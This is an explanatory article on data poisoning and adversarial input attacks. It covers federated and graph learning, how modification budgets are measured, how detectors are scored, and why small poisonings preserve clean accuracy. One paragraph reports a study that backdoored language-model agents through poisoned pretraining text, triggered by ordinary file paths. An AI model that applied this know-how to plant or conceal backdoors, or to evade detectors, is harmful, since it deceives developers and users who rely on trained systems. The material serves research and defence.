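# Stealth in data poisoning and input manipulation: why attackers keep changes small, and what detection methods check

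## Poisoned data, manipulated inputs and collaborative learning

Data poisoning means altering some of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model behaves differently. Input manipulation means altering the input a trained model receives when it makes a prediction. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and lists work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. Most attackers also want their attack to go unnoticed.

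To train a spam filter, for example, a developer collects thousands of emails, each labeled "spam" or "not spam", and turns each one into features, which are numbers such as the count of a certain word. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program compares the formula's outputs with the labels, computes how a small shift in each parameter would change the error (the gradient), shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The developer then tests the model on emails held back from training. The share it classifies correctly is its accuracy, also called clean accuracy to stress that nobody has altered the test emails. Finally, the developer puts the model to use on new emails.

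A poisoner inserts training samples or modifies existing ones, before or during training. The poison rate is the fraction of training samples affected. Input manipulation happens after training, and NIST calls it evasion. In one of NIST's examples, black and white stickers on a road sign cause a vision system to misread it. For both kinds of attack, researchers normally assume a modification budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change.

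### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is useless, which NIST calls availability poisoning. An early case, from 2008, made a spam filter throw out so much legitimate mail that its owner had little reason to keep it running. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong prediction on only one input or a handful. Most input manipulation has the same narrow aim.

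A backdoor is behavior planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The first published backdoor, in 2017, used a small patch in the corner of an image, or a similar mark, as the trigger. The model assigned images with the trigger to the class the attacker chose and classified other images correctly. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

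Backdoor attacks can work without the attacker supplying the trigger, so NIST's description of them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs is no longer quite right. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary file paths in the victim's own requests as triggers. They trained language models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then trained them further on clean data, in several stages, to be agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. This measure is generous to the attacker, though an agent in daily use would offer that many chances. On prompts without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs.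 Poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, against 58.3% for a model trained only on clean text.

### Hospitals with different patients

In the spam example, one developer holds all the data. Often, though, the data are spread across several organizations that cannot or will not pool them. Federated learning lets them train a model together while each keeps its own records. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, distinguish its forms by how the data are divided. Participants hold the same features for different samples in horizontal federated learning, and different features of the same samples in vertical federated learning.

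Hospitals are the natural horizontal case. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, worked with 21 Brazilian hospitals and 17,022 patients. Every hospital recorded the same 22 variables, such as age, heart rate and platelet count, for patients of its own. For two of the models they tested, a round of training went like this. A central server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital trains it further on its own patients and sends back the new parameters, its update. The server averages the updates and sends out the result, and the next round begins. The average gives larger hospitals more say:

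$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the parameters from hospital $k$, $n_k$ for its number of patients and $n$ for the total. The smallest hospital had 86 patients, so its weight in this formula is about 0.5%.

In each round, the server receives a list of parameters and the patient counts from each hospital. It has no access to patient records, labels (who died and who survived), or the training inside a hospital. A dishonest hospital could therefore falsify its records, or skip honest training and make up the parameters, which NIST calls model poisoning. Either way, the server can check only the numbers in the update. Under secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic methods that protect the hospitals' privacy, the server obtains only the sum of the updates, and as *CQSA* (2026) points out, this limits its ability to spot a bad participant. Wichmann and colleagues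 assumed that the hospitals and the server were all honest, which is common in such studies and reasonable if the question is whether collaboration improves predictions.

Hospitals do not always record the same variables, and when they don't, the horizontal pattern needs adjustment. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* describes a system for 30 health facilities that splits the model into modules. Each facility trains and shares only the modules for the variables it collects. The server still receives parameters but no patient data.

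### An insurer, a clinic and a wearable maker

For the vertical case, suppose an insurer wants to predict the risk of insuring each client. A clinic holds the same people's health records, and a wearable device maker holds their activity data. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind.

The parties first work out which people they have in common, using methods that do not reveal the others. The insurer then names a client. The clinic runs that client's record through its own local model, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that people cannot interpret, and sends the embedding to the insurer. The wearable maker does the same with its activity data. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them to its own model to get a prediction. It compares the prediction with the true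 label and sends each partner a gradient, which the partner uses to adjust its local model to reduce the error.

The insurer, as label holder, has the labels, the final model and every party's embeddings, but it never gets the raw health or activity data. The clinic has its own records, its own local model and the gradients sent back to it. It never gets the labels or the wearable maker's embeddings, and Zhao and colleagues argue that in practice it would not know what the insurer is predicting. They stress this because every published attack they examined relied on knowledge about the task that a partner would not have.

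| | Horizontal (hospitals) | Vertical (insurer, clinic, wearable maker) |
|---|---|---|
| Each participant holds | All features and labels for its own patients | Some features of shared clients; only the insurer has labels |
| Server or label holder receives | Model updates, or only their sum | Embeddings from every partner |
| Server or label holder never receives | Patient records, labels, local training | Partners' raw data |
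| Participants get back | The averaged model | Gradients for their own embeddings |
| At prediction time | A hospital can use the model alone | Every party must take part |

The last row matters a good deal for security. A dishonest hospital has no influence on other hospitals' predictions once training is over, but a dishonest wearable maker supplies part of the input to every prediction, so it can poison the training and manipulate the inputs afterward. The insurer also cannot simply drop a partner it suspects, because its model requires that partner's embedding. Without it, the insurer would usually have to rebuild the system from scratch.

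Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, report that very few vertical systems are in real use. To find out why, they sampled databases from a corpus of 100,000, treated each as a separate party, and measured how well the records of related pairs matched. Most vertical methods assume a full match, but only 0.2% of the potential pairs had one. The corpus comes from Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia, and the records of an insurer and a clinic that both store phone numbers would probably match better. Still, a good share of the research on vertical attacks and defenses concerns systems that few organizations use.

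### Graph data

A graph represents things as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A bank might treat accounts as nodes and draw an edge wherever one account has paid another. Each node has features, such as the age of the account, and may have a label, such as "fraudulent".

A graph neural network computes its prediction for a node from the node's own features and those of its neighbors. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning*, give the rule for one widely used type, the graph convolutional network:

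$$H^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(\ell-1)}\,W^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(\ell-1)}$ holds each node's current list of numbers, starting with its raw features. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$, a table of the connections between nodes, mixes each node's numbers with its neighbors'. $W^{(\ell)}$ contains the parameters that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Together, these operations form one layer. After $L$ layers, a node's numbers depend on all nodes within $L$ links of it. The final numbers are the node's embedding, which a classifier uses to make the prediction.

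An attacker can therefore change the prediction for an account without touching the account's features. In a simplified layer that takes a plain average, an account with value 1 and three neighbors of value 1 averages 1. A new edge connecting it to an account with value 0 lowers the average to 0.8. If the account had 99 neighbors of value 1, the same edge would lower the average only to 0.99. Attackers can alter edges in both training data and later inputs, an option that spreadsheets and photographs don't offer, and the effect of one edge depends heavily on where it is added.

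### Two parts of stealth

People call an attack stealthy if the model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. They also call it stealthy if nobody who inspects the data, inputs or updates can pick out the altered ones. An attack can have either property without the other.

A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged and still be easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues tested BackSplitVFL, an attack from the literature, on a two-party dataset of vehicle records. The attack succeeded 87.61% of the time, while clean accuracy was 83.57%, compared with 83.45% without the attack, so an insurer monitoring only accuracy would have missed it. But when Zhao and colleagues scored embeddings by how far they departed from normal ones, those from the attack formed a clearly separate group, even though the attack's designers had limited the embeddings to make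 them inconspicuous. On a set of satellite images, the same attack also reduced accuracy from 66.76% to 57.24%.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that got past five kinds of defense that remove anomalous samples before training. Adding 3% of poisoned samples to a spam filter's training data raised its error on test emails from 3% to 24%. On a set of film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%. These attacks were adaptive, meaning that their designers knew the defense they would face. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried against the same defenses all failed. The defenses were automatic, and a person reading the poisoned samples might have found them odd.

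Attackers also hide their changes in horizontal federated learning. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes malicious updates that degrade the shared model even though their values and their distances from honest updates are plausible. Sometimes data owners themselves make images "unlearnable" by adding changes too faint for people to see, so that others cannot train well on them. Accuracy tests reveal these changes. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a model trained on such images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than with the originals, even though its training included a standard countermeasure.

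An attacker who aims to lower overall accuracy can't also preserve it, which is the first part of stealth. For this reason NIST considers availability poisoning usually detectable from ordinary performance figures, and *CARVY-FL* (2026) likewise calls such attacks relatively easy to detect. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify the samples that caused it, and it shows only after training is done. Developers also need a baseline to notice the drop. A developer who has only ever had the poisoned emails has never seen the 3% error rate, and may conclude that 24% is normal for this kind of filter. Targeted and backdoor attacks that work as intended don't lower overall accuracy, so a defender has to inspect the data, inputs or updates themselves.

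### How to score a detector

Most of these checks give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of altered items they flag, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items they flag.

Suppose an insurer scores five embeddings. Two are altered, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are clean, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the check flags one of the two altered embeddings and one of the three clean ones, so the true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 33%. At 0.35, it flags both altered embeddings and one clean one, so the rates are 100% and 33%. At 0.7, it flags only one altered embedding, so the rates are 50% and 0%.

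ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a random altered item scores higher than a random clean one. The five embeddings make six pairs of one altered and one clean. The altered embedding scores higher in every pair except the one with 0.4 for the altered and 0.6 for the clean, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Wichmann and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how well their models ranked patients who died above patients who survived.

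In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the embeddings had a ROC-AUC close to 1.0 when an attack was effective, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee that a check is usable, because the insurer has to pick one threshold. If it handles a million clean embeddings a year, a false positive rate of even 1% means ten thousand false alarms.

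## Measuring how much was changed

Some modification budgets limit the number of changes, some limit their size, and others restrict which part of the data the attacker controls. The same alteration can be small by one measure and large by another, so whether an attacker changed very little depends on the measure used.

### The number of changes and their size

Suppose a bank describes each account by 100 features, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Write $\delta_i$ for the change an attacker makes to feature $i$. Three measures of the whole alteration are common:

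$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L0 count is the number of features that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature.

| Alteration to one account | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
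|---|---|---|---|
| One feature changes by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four features change by 0.2 each | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All 100 features change by 0.05 each | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The single large change is the smallest alteration under L0, the four moderate changes are the smallest under L2, and the hundred tiny changes are the smallest under L-infinity.

An L0 limit restricts how many features an attacker can change, but each change can be any size. An L-infinity limit, often used in work on images, restricts only the size of each change. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) gives the example of a limit of 8 per pixel. A change of 8 is faint on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, but the attacker may change every pixel. An L2 limit caps the total change, which the attacker can concentrate on one feature or spread over all of them.

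An L-infinity limit also allows a larger total change when a record has more features. Changing every feature by 0.1 moves a record with 38 features by an L2 distance of 0.62, and one with 73 features by 0.85. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes testing a malicious-node detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. On Reddit data with 73 features, the detector's ROC-AUC fell to 0.42 at a limit of 0.1, which is worse than guessing. The detector withstood larger limits on a dataset with 38 features, and the paper gives the smaller number of features as one of two reasons.

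Many graph datasets have binary features, such as whether a document contains a certain word. For these features, L0 and L2 carry the same information, because each flip from 0 to 1 or back adds exactly 1 to the sum of squares. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) notes that the squared L2 norm therefore equals the number of flips. For continuous features, the paper uses the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of a whole table of nodes and features. Edges are usually binary too, so edge budgets are normally counts.

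### Rates and shares

The poison rate measures the share of samples that were altered, but not which samples the attacker picked or how much each one changed. If a data owner adds a faint pattern to every image, the poison rate is 100% even though the L-infinity norm is tiny. Someone who inserts three invented emails per hundred has a low poison rate but can write anything in those emails. The rate also doesn't show the absolute number of altered samples. A rate of 0.1% is ten emails out of 10,000, but a million documents out of a billion.

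The equivalent for graphs is the attack rate, the number of altered edges divided by the number of original edges. It does not show where the altered edges are.

A feature budget can also be set as a percentage. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, let the attacker alter between 1% and 10% of each node's features, but this budget does not limit how many nodes the attacker may alter. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) caps both the number of nodes altered and the features altered per node. Neither cap applies to an attacker who only adds new nodes. For that case, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) sets separate budgets for the new nodes, the edges of each, and their features.

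In collaborative training, researchers also state what share of the participants is dishonest. Chen and colleagues tested one dishonest participant among two, four or eight (50%, 25% or 12.5%), and they consider 50% unrealistic. They divided the features at random, but a participant's influence does not depend only on how many features it holds. They scored each participant's contribution by the joint model's accuracy with that participant's data alone. The correlation between the attacker's contribution and its success rate was 0.91 with two participants and 0.47 with eight.

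The share of participants an attacker controls is an equally loose measure in horizontal federated learning. Each of the 21 Brazilian hospitals is 4.8% of the participants, but the smallest has a weight of about 0.5% in the average. The weight doesn't cap a hospital's influence, because it multiplies whatever numbers the hospital sends. If the smallest hospital falsifies a parameter by 1,000, the average moves by about 5.

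### Two limits on one attack

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, write an attack on a graph as an optimization problem with two constraints:

$$\min_{\hat{G}} \; P(\hat{G}; f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{A}-A\| + \|\hat{X}-X\| \le \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad U(\hat{G}\mid G) \le \delta$$

The original graph $G$ has a table of connections $A$ and a table of features $X$, and hats mark the altered versions. $P$ is the performance of the model $f$ on the altered graph, which the attacker tries to minimize. The first constraint allows at most $\Delta$ edits. In the second, $U$ measures how different the altered graph looks from the original, and $\delta$ is the largest difference the attacker will accept. If the attacker changes only edges, $\Delta$ is the attack rate times the number of original edges.

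In photographs, limiting how much each pixel changes can also keep the changes invisible. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that graphs are different because the smallest possible change is a whole edge and nobody can check a large graph by looking at it. They argue that a budget limiting the number of changes might therefore not be enough to keep an attack unnoticed, especially if the budget is large.

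The two limits also have different origins, since $\Delta$ reflects the attacker's resources and $\delta$ reflects what the defender checks. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) justifies a budget on the grounds that altering each edge probably takes some of those resources. In a network of scientific papers, four false citations within one subfield use up as much of $\Delta$ as four to unrelated fields, but they are probably less conspicuous. An attacker can also use up a large $\Delta$ without changing any node's number of neighbors, by removing one edge for every edge added. A defender who checks only those numbers would not notice the changes.

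In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) omit the second constraint and limit only the number of edges changed. The one noticeability rule they found in the literature compares how many neighbors nodes have before and after the attack, and they consider it arbitrary and equivalent to adding one more weak defense. That is a fair objection to the rule, but an experiment that limits only the number of edits measures how much damage they can do and doesn't show whether a defender would notice them.

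The first constraint is problematic because it counts changes to edges and features together. In the version by Zügner and colleagues, flipping one word in one document counts the same as adding or removing one edge. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still describes a single budget for either kind of change. Mujkanovic and colleagues list the balance between the two as an open problem, and there is no obvious way to decide how many false words should count as much as one false citation.

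### Global and local budgets

Take a network of 2,700 papers joined by 5,400 citation links, with the direction of the links ignored. It is about the size of Cora, a standard test dataset with 2,708 papers and 5,278 links. Each link touches two papers, so the average paper has

$$\frac{2 \times 5{,}400}{2{,}700} = 4$$

neighbors. This number of neighbors is the paper's degree. An attack rate of 5% allows $0.05 \times 5{,}400 = 270$ altered edges.

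Suppose an attacker adds four edges to a single paper that already had four. The attack rate is $4/5{,}400$, or 0.07%, far below 5%, but the change is drastic for that paper because its degree has doubled. In the simplified layer that takes a plain average, a paper and its four neighbors, all with value 1, average to 1. Adding four neighbors with value 0 lowers the average to $5/9$, or 0.56.

A limit on the total would even let the attacker attach all 270 edges to this paper, which would bring its degree to 274 and the average to 0.02. At the same 5% rate, the attacker could instead use the 270 edges to give 540 papers one new neighbor each.

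Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, criticize earlier work on defenses for setting only such a global budget. They calculate that on Cora-ML, a related citation network, a budget of 5% of the edges permits 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbors. The 798 appears to count every edge twice, once in each direction. Chen and colleagues list a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, which gives the same average of 5.68, and 5% of 7,981 is 399. The criticism still holds, since 399 is about 70 times the average number of neighbors.

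Such differences make published rates hard to compare. Chen and colleagues give the average degree of the same graph as 2.84, because they divide edges by nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues use a version of Cora-ML with 5,069 edges, and Jo and colleagues use one with 8,158, so 5% of Cora-ML's edges can mean 253 or 408.

A local budget limits the changes at each node. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attack single nodes, they set it as a percentage of the target's degree, so at 70% an attacker may change seven edges of a node that has ten. The four new edges in the example amount to a local budget of 100% and a global rate of 0.07%.

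Local budgets have the opposite gap. If the attacker may change two edges at every paper, each neighborhood stays recognizable, but the total can reach $2{,}700 \times 2 / 2 = 2{,}700$ edges, half of all the links in the network. Neither budget can replace the other, because a global budget measures how much of the graph has changed and a local budget measures how much one node's surroundings have changed.

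Researchers who try to prove that a model withstands every attack within a budget often limit changes both across the whole graph and at each node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) does this for edges. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses nine limits. Eight of them cover additions and deletions of features and edges, each limited separately for the whole graph and for each node. The ninth limits how many nodes the attacker controls.

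### Whether altering features is subtler than altering edges

Chen and colleagues (2024) chose to alter features in the training data for two reasons. They consider feature edits subtler because each edit affects only a few feature dimensions, while an edge affects all of them. The model should also keep its performance on its main task as far as possible, since most features stay unchanged.

The first reason comes from how a graph neural network mixes each node's features with its neighbors'. In a table with one row per node and one column per feature, adding an edge blends one node's whole row into another's, while editing one feature changes only that column, in the rows of the node and its neighbors.

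*Graph-Fraudster* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Its attack alters edges precisely because an edge affects all the features of the target. The two papers are compatible, since the earlier attack was designed to have the strongest effect on a prediction and the later one to keep training looking normal. The 2024 attack also alters edges, at prediction time. But the observation concerns how far a change reaches, not whether anyone would notice it. The 2024 experiments don't settle that question either, because the two alternative ways of altering training data in the comparison also change features.

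Changing a single input feature can shift a node's whole list of numbers after one layer, because when the network applies its parameters, each input feature normally contributes to every output number. An inspector who has only the embeddings would therefore not see the edit as a change confined to one column.

Editing a feature changes much less than adding an edge when the data are dense, meaning that nearly every entry is nonzero. A new edge shifts almost the entire row, whereas an attacker can change an account's age by a day and leave the rest alone. In word data, where most entries are zero, feature edits can change as many entries as a new edge does. Suppose a participant holds 700 word features, about half of Cora's 1,433, and each paper contains ten of those words. A paper and its four neighbors then have at most 50 different words among them, and a new neighbor adds at most ten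 more. The new edge can therefore change at most 60 of the 700 mixed values, because the others were zero and stay zero. A feature budget of 10% allows 70 edits to the paper itself. At most ten of these can remove words, so an attacker who uses the whole budget adds at least 60 words to a paper that had ten.

Cora and Citeseer, two of the five datasets that Chen and colleagues used, have binary word features. On such data, a feature edit can be both wider and more obvious than an edge edit. An attacker can't make feature edits less noticeable by using fractional values. Jo and colleagues point out that some attacks put such values into binary features, which makes the edits immediately detectable.

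It also matters which feature the attacker changes. Adding a word to one more paper raises its count by a third if it occurs in three papers, but by only 0.1% if it occurs in 900. Even a common word can look odd among words it rarely appears with, so the test that Zügner and colleagues proposed checks whether an added word normally appears alongside the document's other words. An L0 count gives all these edits equal weight. A scorer that Jo and colleagues trained separated altered features from clean ones with a ROC-AUC between 0.77 and 0.94, which suggests that altered features are usually not hard to find.

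Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on clean data fell when too large a share of the features was altered, which limits the claim about the main task.

Finally, the attacker has to be able to make the change. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) argues that in fraud detection, edges are easier to change than features, since a criminal can create fake transactions but can hardly change a customer's recorded age. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) describes feature changes as typically easier to implement, because they leave the graph's structure fixed. The first view is more plausible when the attacker is a bank customer. A dishonest participant in vertical federated learning, however, keeps the records itself and can rewrite any feature it holds.

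## Why small changes leave normal accuracy intact

If an attacker alters 20 of the 10,000 emails that a spam filter learns from, the filter will usually still sort ordinary mail about as well as before. This has three common explanations. A suitably trained model barely changes when a few of its training samples do (stability). In a graph, an edit affects only the nodes within a few links of it (locality). And a backdoor affects inputs that ordinary testing leaves out (specificity). Only stability and locality depend on the change being small.

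### How far one sample can move a model

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, worked out how much a trained model can depend on a single training example. They considered training that looks for the model $f$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i) + \lambda \|f\|^2$$

The loss $\ell(f, z_i)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z_i$. The second term, called regularization, penalizes large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

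The proof compares the best model trained with one example to the best model trained without it, a distance $\Delta$ apart. Each model minimizes its own training objective, and because of the penalty, replacing it with the other model raises that objective by at least $\lambda\Delta^2$. The two increases therefore total at least $2\lambda\Delta^2$. Since the objectives differ only in the missing example's term, this total equals the change in that example's share of the average loss. That change is at most $\sigma\kappa\Delta/n$, where $\kappa$ is the largest size of an input and $\sigma$ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the model's output. So $\Delta$ is at most $\sigma\kappa/(2\lambda n)$, and the loss at any input changes by at most $\sigma^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$.

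Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, which doubles the limit. An attacker who replaces $k$ examples can do so one at a time, so the limits add up:

$$\left|\ell(f_{\text{poisoned}}, z) - \ell(f_{\text{clean}}, z)\right| \le \frac{k\,\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda n}$$

With $\sigma = \kappa = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the limit is $20/1{,}000 = 0.02$.

This limit applies to the loss, while accuracy depends on the number of errors. A filter typically computes a score and classifies an email as spam if the score is above zero, so a tiny shift can change the classification of an email that scores near zero. For the hinge loss, which many linear filters use, the score also moves by at most 0.02, and with these numbers all scores lie between about -3.2 and 3.2. If 1% of ordinary emails score within 0.02 of zero, the attack can lower accuracy by at most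 one percentage point. If many more emails score that close to zero, accuracy could fall much further even though the change in loss stays within the limit.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game in which every case is borderline. A learner sees a series of coin tosses and has to predict one more. Before the learner sees the tosses, an attacker who knows the answer may change a small share of them. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so an attacker who changes about 1% of the tosses can nearly always make the majority differ from the answer. A learner that follows the majority is then wrong almost every time instead of half the time, even though the share of heads has moved by only about one percentage point.

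Randomized learners do better because their predictions change gradually. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error at a targeted input is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\eta$ is the poison rate and $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the model class can label in every possible way, a measure of its flexibility. For 20 poisoned emails in 10,000 and $d = 10$, this gives 0.14. For a linear filter with 500 word features at the same poison rate, $d$ is about 500 and the formula gives 1, which means no protection.

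That result is compatible with the limit of 0.02 because the two measure different things. Chornomaz and colleagues compare the learner with the best model in the class, while Bousquet and Elisseeff compare a regularized model with itself. Bousquet and Elisseeff also point out that a stable algorithm must make a significant number of errors on its training data. A developer who uses a heavy penalty can get a filter that is very stable but was never very accurate.

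### When a few samples are enough for a backdoor

The stability bound holds at every input within the size limit, so it also applies to the inputs an attacker targets. If 20 poisoned emails can't move any score by more than 0.02, they also can't plant a backdoor that reverses confident decisions. If a backdoor does succeed with so few samples, the bound's assumptions don't hold for that model, and its owner can't use the bound to explain why accuracy on clean inputs stayed intact.

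The bound assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for training to settle in. Neural networks don't meet this assumption, so the bound doesn't apply to the language models that Hu and colleagues backdoored with 0.1% poisoned text.

Linear models can fail the other premises. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned sample can be enough, even with regularization and even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. Their learner minimizes

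$$\frac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f, z_i)$$

Dividing by $Cn$ turns this into the earlier formula with $\lambda = 1/(2Cn)$, so the factor $1/(\lambda n)$ in the stability bound equals $2C$. If $C$ stays fixed as the developer collects more emails, the penalty weakens and the bound on one email's influence does not shrink.

The attacker also chooses the size of the poisoned sample, so $\kappa$ can be huge. With 10,000 clean samples of length at most 1, and a poisoned direction whose cosine similarity to each of them is at most 0.1, the proof for linear classifiers requires a poisoned sample about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. The poison rate is 0.01%, but the change is enormous in L2 norm. A developer could block the attack constructed in the proof by capping the length of every record. The cap might not be enough in practice, since Peinemann and colleagues report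 complete success on real datasets with far shorter samples. They did not study whether a defender would notice the poisoned sample.

A cruder argument from smallness works without convexity. If a share $\rho$ of the data is poisoned, the model's error on the mixture is

$$e_{\text{mix}} = (1-\rho)\,e_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,e_{\text{poison}}$$

so the clean error is at most $e_{\text{mix}}/(1-\rho)$. Peinemann and colleagues use a bound of this form for their single sample. With a poison rate of 0.2% and a 3% error on the mixture, the clean error is at most 3.006%. The same equation puts no useful limit on the poisoned part, which the model may learn perfectly or not at all. This asymmetry is a good part of the reason that a low poison rate can go together with a strong backdoor.

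The premise is that the model does well on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The spam filter that Koh and colleagues poisoned did poorly on it. Its error on clean mail was 24%, so its error on the mixture must have been at least 23%. The poisoned samples were designed to conflict with the ordinary task, and they raised the error even though the poison rate was low.

In federated learning, a dishonest hospital can falsify all its records, so an attack can alter many samples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) assumes that $b$ of $N$ participants are dishonest and that the server discards the most scattered updates before averaging. The paper examines how strongly the model depends on any single honest record, because a model that depends heavily on individual records tends to do worse on new data. For convex losses, the ordinary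 term in this dependence is one divided by the number of honest records, and participants who falsify their data add a term of order $b/(N-b)$. With one dishonest hospital among 21, the added term is 0.05, while the ordinary term would be about 1/16,000 if the 17,022 patients were spread evenly. More patients per hospital would shrink only the ordinary term.

Participants who send arbitrary updates can do more harm than those who train on false records, because they can react to what the others send, while false records are fixed before training starts. When a third of the participants or somewhat more are dishonest, arbitrary updates add a term of order $\sqrt{b/(N-b)}$. If 7 of 21 hospitals are dishonest, this term is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for false data, ignoring constant factors. Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound for smaller groups of attackers, so it's unclear how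 large the difference is when only one or two hospitals cheat.

### How far an edit travels in a graph

Each layer of a graph neural network mixes information only between direct neighbors, so in a network with $L$ layers, altering an edge affects only nodes within $L$ links of its endpoints. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) points out that with two layers, an edit has to fall within one or two links of a node to change its prediction.

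In the network of 2,700 papers, suppose that every paper has exactly four neighbors. Each endpoint of a new edge then has 4 papers one link away and at most $4 \times 3 = 12$ papers two links away. Counting the endpoints themselves, the edit reaches at most

$$2 \times (1 + 4 + 12) = 34$$

papers, or 1.3% of the network. Even if all 34 predictions became wrong, accuracy across the network would drop by only 1.3 points.

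The reach depends on how the network combines neighbors. A graph convolutional network weights each link by the degrees of both its ends, so a new link also changes how strongly its endpoints influence their existing neighbors. The simplified layer takes a plain average, which leaves that influence unchanged, so the effect stops one link sooner and reaches 10 papers.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* uses locality to prove stronger robustness guarantees than methods that examine each prediction separately. Those methods assume the attacker can choose a different altered graph for each prediction, while a real attacker has to attack all the predictions with the same altered graph.

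The estimate of 34 is too low when the graph has hubs, which are nodes with very many neighbors. Suppose one paper has 200 neighbors, each with a degree of four. An edge between this hub and an ordinary paper can reach $1 + 200 + 600 = 801$ papers on the hub's side and 17 on the other, about 30% of the network. An edge that ends at one of the hub's neighbors also reaches many papers, because the hub's other 199 neighbors are two links away. The average degree understates this reach because hubs have so many links that a walk of one or two steps is likely to arrive at one.

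But a change can reach many nodes without doing them much harm. *Structack* (2021) describes an experiment that added random edges, equal to 5% of the original number, between nodes grouped by degree. Accuracy stayed higher when the edges linked high-degree nodes than when they linked low-degree ones. This fits the earlier example of averages, in which a new neighbor made much less difference to an account with 99 neighbors than to one with three. Edges between distant nodes also did more harm than edges between nearby ones.

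Some defenses undo this protection. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked one that replaces the table of connections with a simplified version built from its strongest patterns. Nodes with many links dominate those patterns, and the strongest attacks connected nodes with very many links. Because the simplification uses the whole table, the number of links no longer limits an edit's effect.

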